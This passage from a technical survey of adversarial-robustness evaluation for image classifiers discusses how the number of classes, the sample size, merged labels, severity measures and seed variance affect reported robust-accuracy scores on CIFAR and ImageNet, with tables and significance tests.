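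Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference to robust accuracy, but reducing it to four or two clearly raised it. The training images, the test question and the constant classifier's score were the same for every model, so they can't explain the gain. A weaker attack on the models with more labels can't explain it either, because that would have made those models look more robust.

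Qian and colleagues then built a ten-class classifier from ten "this class or not" networks, where the most confident network decides the label. Under PGD-20, it beat a single ten-class network by 0.8 to 2.2 points for ResNets and by 3.3 to 8 points for a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The combined classifier has ten times as many weights. Qian and colleagues did not test it with AutoAttack, so the smaller gains may disappear under a stronger evaluation.

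Later experiments suggest the opposite. *Feature Averaging* (2024) used two-class tasks, odd against even digits on MNIST and the first five classes against the last five on CIFAR-10. One ResNet-18 trained only on the two merged labels. Another trained on all ten labels, and its two-class prediction was the side with the larger sum of logits. Under PGD with a range of Euclidean limits on the perturbation, the network trained on ten labels was more robust on both datasets.

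The theory behind this result covers a simple two-layer network and data that form k well-separated clusters. If the clusters are merged into two labels, the network learns one averaged pattern for each label. Training on the cluster labels instead produces a network that learns each cluster separately and is harder to fool. An attacker can fool the first network with a change about 1/√k times as large as the second requires, or about a third as large with ten clusters.

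Both findings may be right. Qian and colleagues used adversarial training, while the networks in *Feature Averaging* had ordinary training. Fine labels may help an ordinarily trained network learn more robust patterns, but force an adversarially trained one to learn boundaries that the test question doesn't need. The merged tasks also differ, with one class against nine in one study and five against five in the other. Running both kinds of training on the same merged labels would show which difference matters.

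*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) provides the clearest evidence for robust models with many classes. It reports results for networks trained on random subsets of ImageNet with 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 classes. Its training method makes it possible to prove that no change to an image within a Euclidean limit of 1 alters a given prediction. Between 100 and 1,000 classes, the accuracy of an ordinary network differed by 10%, while both the clean accuracy and the provable accuracy of the robust network dropped by 30%. Because the evaluation uses no attack, the comparison cannot be distorted by attacks being weaker at large K. The suggested reason for the drop is that training must keep a gap between every pair of neighbouring classes, and there is less room for these gaps as the number of classes grows. However, the proofs could become looser with more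 classes, and the subsets came from a single random order.

Results from black-box attacks are mixed. According to *From Attack to Defense* (2024), the SimBA attack needed more noise when a dataset had fewer classes. But two other attacks needed much less noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models than on ImageNet models, which have the most classes but also by far the largest images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gives a geometric explanation for why more classes should reduce robustness. With many classes, an image's internal representation is nearly at right angles to almost every class's weight vector, so small changes to many unrelated logits can add up. The paper's experiments show that a different final layer improves robustness on three datasets, but they don't vary the number of classes by itself.

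### The same architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Readers usually need to consider how the number of classes affects a score when they compare two datasets, but published scores rarely come from controlled experiments. RobustBench lists several methods that researchers used to train the same architecture on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The strongest is a WideResNet-70-16 that Wang, Pang and others published in 2023.

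| Model | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | Correct-only fool rate, 10 classes | Correct-only fool rate, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.67% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| PreActResNet-18, 1 million synthetic images | 83.53% | 56.66% | 56.87% | 28.50% | 32.2% | 49.9% |
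| WideResNet-34-10, no extra data | 85.36% | 56.17% | 60.38% | 28.86% | 34.2% | 52.2% |
| XCiT-L12 | 91.73% | 57.58% | 70.76% | 35.08% | 37.2% | 50.4% |

The WideResNet-70-16's adversarial accuracy drops 28 points from one dataset to the other. Adjusting both scores for chance only narrows the gap to 25.3 points, so the difference in chance accuracy accounts for little of it.

Lower clean accuracy accounts for part of the 28-point gap in adversarial accuracy between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. If the CIFAR-100 model kept its clean accuracy but had the CIFAR-10 model's fool rate, its adversarial accuracy would be 57.0%, so about 14 points come from lower clean accuracy and 14 from a higher fool rate. If we instead start from the CIFAR-10 model and raise its fool rate to that of the CIFAR-100 model, about 10 points come from clean accuracy and 18 from fool rate. For all four models,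 attacks succeed on a larger share of correct predictions with 100 classes than with 10.

Besides having a larger K, CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The 50 million synthetic images used to train each WideResNet-70-16 also give CIFAR-100 a tenth as many per class. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, reports a consistent finding that robust accuracy takes more training images than the same level of clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert measured the effect on subsets of CIFAR-10, where each doubling of the training set raised provable accuracy by about five points. If the same rule held per class, a tenfold cut, which is a little over three halvings, would account for about 17 points, more than half of the gap. This is only a rough guide, since their networks were much weaker and they limited the Euclidean length of the change to each image.

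CIFAR-100's classes are also more alike than CIFAR-10's. They include five kinds of tree, such as maple and oak, in pictures 32 pixels wide. Changing a model's prediction from one tree to another generally takes a smaller perturbation than changing it from truck to frog. The published gap between the two datasets may be slightly too small, because AutoAttack targets at most nine classes, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but not in CIFAR-100.

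Results on Tiny-ImageNet suggest that the number of classes alone does not determine the score. An 18-block network from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* had no proof of robustness for 17.8% of its correct predictions on CIFAR-10, 30.0% on CIFAR-100 and 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. The figure barely changed between the last two datasets, although the number of classes doubled from 100 to 200. Both have 500 training images per class, which fits the idea that images per class matter a good deal. Tiny-ImageNet's pictures are larger, so this is not a clean comparison either.

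### Merging classes

Some researchers merge ImageNet classes to avoid the difficulty of using all 1,000. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduces Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of the classes into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The paper explains that adversarial training on the full dataset was much harder and needed too much computation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the same nine groups.

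A high score on Restricted ImageNet is weak evidence of robustness on ImageNet. The 2018 paper uses a per-pixel budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, a third of the usual 4/255. The groups are also very uneven, since dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right on 58.1% of the relevant images. With nine classes, 1/K is 11.1%, and this classifier would still score 53% after adjusting for chance. An evaluator should either use the share of the largest class as the baseline or draw the same number of test images from every group.

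Another option is to train on all 1,000 classes and merge them only when scoring. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) does this with 16 groups covering 207 classes, so that anyone can enter a standard ImageNet model. A group's score is the average probability of its member classes.

When classes are merged, the rule for combining their probabilities can change the predicted label. Suppose a model gives three dog breeds probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, a single cat class 0.40 and a truck class 0.05. Summing the breed probabilities gives 0.55 for dog, so the model predicts "dog". Averaging them gives 0.18 for dog against 0.40 for cat, so it predicts "cat". A paper that merges classes should therefore state which rule it uses.

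The attack has to use the merged labels too. An ordinary attack on a 1,000-class model will often change the prediction from one dog breed to another, which counts as a failed attack once all the dogs are one class. The model then looks more robust than it is, because the attack uses its perturbation budget on a change that doesn't matter. Computing the loss from the merged scores fixes this, because every step then pushes the image out of its merged class.

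A simpler way to reduce K is to choose a few classes without merging any. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before classification, first on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and then on 1,000 random images from all of ImageNet. On Imagenette, accuracy under the better defences stayed almost constant as the attack budget grew. On ImageNet it fell noticeably, and the defences also reduced accuracy more when there was no attack. Broadly the same defences worked on both, so a small subset may be good enough for comparing defences, although it overstates how well each one works.

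### How bad a flip is

Adversarial accuracy, like every fool rate, counts a flip between two dog breeds the same as one from a dog to a truck. Mopuri and colleagues proposed three measures that tell such flips apart:

- FR@K counts an attack as successful only if it pushes the original label out of the model's top K guesses. K here is a rank and not the number of classes. With K = 1, it is the ordinary flip rate.
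- QI-Wup counts a flip only if the old and new labels are far apart in meaning. It uses the Wu-Palmer score, which measures how close two words are in a hierarchy of concepts, and ignores flips between labels that score 0.7 or more.
- QI-Vis counts a flip only if the two classes look different to the network, judged by the angle between their weight vectors in its last layer.

Attacks with similar fool rates can differ greatly on these measures. In a test by Mopuri and colleagues on 10,000 ImageNet images, DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place. They summarised each attack by the area under its FR@K curve, which is larger if the attack pushes the label further down. On GoogLeNet, the area was 0.83 for PGD and 0.02 for DeepFool. Universal patterns moved predictions further in meaning from the original label than most attacks made for a single image, because they send many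 unrelated images to the same few labels.

The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. Mopuri and colleagues set them so that about 95% of class pairs count as different. Classes with different meanings can also look alike. Brain coral and jackfruit look similar in photographs, but their Wu-Palmer score is only 0.46, so QI-Wup counts a flip between them as serious. Someone who deploys a classifier might do better to write down how harmful each kind of mistake would be for their task.

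These measures lose their purpose when there are few classes. With two classes, a label can only flip to the other one, so QI-Wup equals either the flip rate or zero, depending on which side of the cut-off that pair of classes falls on.

Top-5 scoring, common on ImageNet, has the same problem. It counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five classes with the highest logits. A classifier that always gives the same five guesses scores 0.5% on 1,000 balanced classes, 5% on 100 and 50% on ten. With five classes or fewer, every classifier scores 100%, and no attack can lower that. A targeted attack succeeds under top-5 scoring if its chosen label reaches the top five, which would happen half the time with ten classes if the model ranked them at random. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* gives both top-1 and top-5 success rates for ImageNet but a single rate for CIFAR-100.

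## How many images and runs a score needs

An adversarial accuracy of 70% on CIFAR-10 means that the model classified 7,000 of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Another 10,000 images from the same classes would give a slightly different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test items as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical pool, so the score estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The paper covers language model evaluations, but the same statistics apply to images.

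### The margin of error

After an attack, the model's label for each image is either right or wrong. If the score is a and the test has n images, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score contains the true figure in about 95% of samples. For a score of 70% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.21/10,000), or 0.46 points, so the margin is about ±0.9 points. On 1,000 images it is ±2.8 points.

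| Images | Margin at 20% | Margin at 50% | Margin at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±9.8 | ±9.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 |
| 2,500 | ±1.6 | ±2.0 | ±1.8 |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±1.0 | ±0.9 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. On a balanced two-class test with 1,000 images, an adversarial accuracy of 52% is within the margin of error of the 50% that a classifier gets by always giving the same label.

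The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gets none of 1,000 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a larger test might well find a few correct labels. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives a range of 0% to 0.38% here. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) uses it for the success rates of attacks that reconstruct training images, some of which are only a few percent.

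A larger test set does not correct for a weak attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Pang and others had 89.48% adversarial accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, with a margin of error of ±0.6 points, but a better attack reduced the accuracy to zero. The margin accounts only for the choice of images, which can raise or lower the measured accuracy, whereas a weak attack can only raise it.

### Two models on the same images

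The fourth and fifth models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 have adversarial accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%. The 0.38-point gap is smaller than either model's margin of error. Ranks 25 and 26 differ by 0.01 points, or one image. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), leaderboards that compare average scores without standard errors can mislead, because they present every difference as meaningful.

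Comparing the two margins is too pessimistic, however, because it treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of photographs, when both models labelled the same 10,000. If the sample happens to contain many hard images, both scores fall and the gap between them hardly changes. Miller therefore recommends working with the difference between the two models' results on each image.

Most images drop out of this calculation, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. Let b be the number of images that only the first model labels correctly and c the number that only the second does. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

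$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The leaderboard does not give b and c. For the models in fourth and fifth place, b − c must be 38, but the total could be much larger. Here are three invented possibilities:

| | Very similar models | Fairly similar models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first is right (b) | 169 | 519 | 2,083 |
| Only the second is right (c) | 131 | 481 | 2,045 |
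| Gap | 0.38 points | 0.38 points | 0.38 points |
| 95% range for the gap | 0.04 to 0.72 | −0.24 to 1.00 | −0.88 to 1.64 |

Only in the first column does the range exclude zero. The last column gives the same range as a comparison that ignores the pairing.

McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes for two classifiers with the same test set, turns this into a yes-or-no answer. If the models are equally good, each image on which only one of them is right is like a coin toss. The test statistic is

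$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would come up less than 5% of the time by chance. With b − c at 38, that requires b + c to be at most 356. When b + c is below 25, an exact coin-toss calculation is better, and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to it at that point.

If exactly one of the two models were right on 10% of images, as in the middle column, distinguishing a 0.38-point gap from chance would take about 27,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. Many of the models can be downloaded, so for a particular pair a reader can count b and c, the numbers of images that only one model or only the other gets right.

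On a long leaderboard, some differences can be due to luck, since about five in 100 comparisons of equally good models will pass a 5% significance test. Talluri corrects for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 21 tests, a difference had to pass at the 0.24% level.

### Fool rates and classes rest on fewer images

The lowest-ranked CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 53.83%, so 1,000 test images would leave about 540 for a correct-only fool rate. Its fool rate is 64.8%, with a margin of ±4.0 points on 540 images, compared with ±2.4 points for its adversarial accuracy on all 1,000. A paper that reports a fool rate "on 1,000 images" should therefore state whether that was the number before or after removing misclassified images.

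Scores for single classes are based on even fewer images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and CIFAR-100 has 100. At an accuracy of 30%, the margin of error is ±2.8 points for a CIFAR-10 class and ±9.0 points for a CIFAR-100 class.

Singling out the worst class is also risky when there are 100 classes. If every class in CIFAR-100 had a true adversarial accuracy of 30% and was tested on 100 images, the weakest class would typically score about 19% and the strongest about 42% by chance alone. A worst-class score on CIFAR-100 means little unless it is compared with the spread expected by chance.

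The class differences on CIFAR-10 are far too large to be sampling error. The adversarially trained network that Zhi and colleagues tested scored 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats, each with a margin of error under 3 points. Under attack, it most often confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared the robustness of individual classes across 17 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's list for Euclidean limits. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the models, and "automobile" was the strongest in 10 of the 17. Because the models came from different training methods, the paper suggests that a class's weakness comes from the data rather than the training.

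They scored the models without attacking them. For each image, they took the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability, set this to zero if the model was wrong, multiplied it by about 1.25 and averaged over the class. They present the result as a proven lower limit on the change needed to alter the label. That can't be right as it stands, because multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't move the decision boundaries but pushes the score of every correctly labelled image towards 1.25. The ranking of the classes within a model is more believable, and the attack by Zhi and colleagues also found cats to be weak.

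Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes. This may be partly arithmetic, because a model whose scores are all close to zero has little room for a gap.

### What changes from one run to the next

Repeating an evaluation on the same test images can change the score, but the change is usually small if only the attack's random seed differs. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports three runs of one attack against eleven models, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points for a single model and 0.3 points for the average. This black-box attack has to estimate its direction from the model's outputs, so it is probably noisier than PGD. Melis and colleagues also found that random starts made little difference to AutoAttack.

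More seeds do not make up for too few images. Five runs on 1,000 images produce 5,000 results, but if those images happen to be easy, they are easy in all five runs.

Retraining the network with a different seed can matter more. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 networks from several fast training methods, most of them over three seeds. At a budget of 8/255, the standard deviations were between 0.09 and 0.34 points. At 32/255, one method scored 7.89% with a standard deviation of 2.62 points, a third of the score. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs.

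A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. If the results follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the published one.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each at 99.4% clean accuracy. They ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the label, on the first 100 test images. At a budget of 0.007, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. On a two-class task, spotting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

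Le and Cao compare this with eleven papers that claimed gains in provable robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and conclude that such gains are unconvincing. They are right about the missing intervals, but their experiment probably exaggerates the noise in those papers. They used ordinary training and MNIST budgets about a fortieth of the usual 0.3. In that range, the average share of images proven robust fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference between two networks could change the score a lot.

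The number of training seeds needed also depends on the claim. Someone deploying one particular network needs only that network's score. Showing that one training method is better than another requires several networks from each, trained with different seeds, because a single pair may differ by luck.

An unexplained "±0.3" could refer to repeated attacks, repeated training or the sample of images. Talluri avoids this confusion by stating that the five seeds change the choice of data for one measure and the starting point of the attack for PGD.

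### Cheaper evaluations

Evaluators who can't run the full test usually use fewer images, a weaker attack or both. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* did both, with a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images, 40 steps instead of 100 and no FAB. It reports scores about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench and attributes the difference to borderline images that the model still classifies correctly under the shorter attack.

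RobustBench lists the full-test scores of the same models, so the estimate is easy to check:

| Model | Clean, quarter | Clean, full | Adversarial, quarter | Adversarial, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and others, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 92.16% | 67.7% | 67.73% |
| Wang, Pang and others, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.25% | 71.3% | 70.69% |
| Jia and others, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 85.66% | 58.0% | 57.61% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.68% | 74.1% | 73.71% |
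| Cui and others, CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 73.85% | 38.6% | 39.18% |
| Wang, Pang and others, CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 75.22% | 42.7% | 42.67% |
| Jia and others, CIFAR-100 | 65.9% | 67.31% | 31.5% | 31.91% |

The estimate fits three of the four CIFAR-10 models, whose scores were 0.4 to 0.6 points too high. On CIFAR-100, two scores were too low and one was almost exact. A weaker attack can't lower adversarial accuracy, so the choice of images must have lowered those two scores. All three CIFAR-100 models also had clean accuracy 0.8 to 1.6 points lower on the quarter than on the full set, so the sampled images were probably harder than average.

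The score on a random quarter of the test set can easily be 1.5 points above or below the score on the full set. That is more than the shorter attack would add to the score. Running the 40-step and 100-step attacks on the same 2,500 images would have removed this noise and isolated the effect of using fewer steps.

The shortened test can still compare models on the same images if the attack is equally strong against each. The paper's new final layer raised the CIFAR-100 score of the model by Wang, Pang and others from 42.7% to 43.1%, or about ten images out of 2,500. By the exact version of McNemar's test, a gain of ten images is distinguishable from chance only if one version is right and the other wrong on no more than 20 images. The same layer raised the score of the CIFAR-10 model by Jia and others by 5.6 points, or about 140 images, which is much harder to explain by chance.

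If something has to be cut, it is safer to cut images than attack strength. Using a quarter of the images doubles the margin of error, from ±0.9 to ±1.8 points at 70%, but readers can calculate that margin from the number of images. A shorter attack may miss adversarial examples, and the only way to count them is to run the longer one.

### What to report with a score

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues asks for the threat model, the clean accuracy, every setting of the attack and success counted image by image. It has no item for the number of classes, test images or training seeds. A reader who wants to interpret a robustness figure needs all of these:

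- the number of classes K, and the share of the largest class if the test set is unbalanced
- the clean accuracy on the same images
- the perturbation budget, with the type of limit and the pixel scale
- the attack, with its loss, steps, step size, restarts and target classes, and the rule for counting an image as broken
- the denominator, meaning all images, those the model labelled correctly, or those that every compared model labelled correctly
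- the number of images in that denominator and how the evaluator chose them
- the number of seeds, and whether they changed the attack, the training or the choice of images

The RobustBench leader, one trained network, has 93.68% clean accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which are split evenly among ten classes. Its adversarial accuracy on the same images is 73.71% (±0.9 points) under standard AutoAttack with a per-pixel budget of 8/255.
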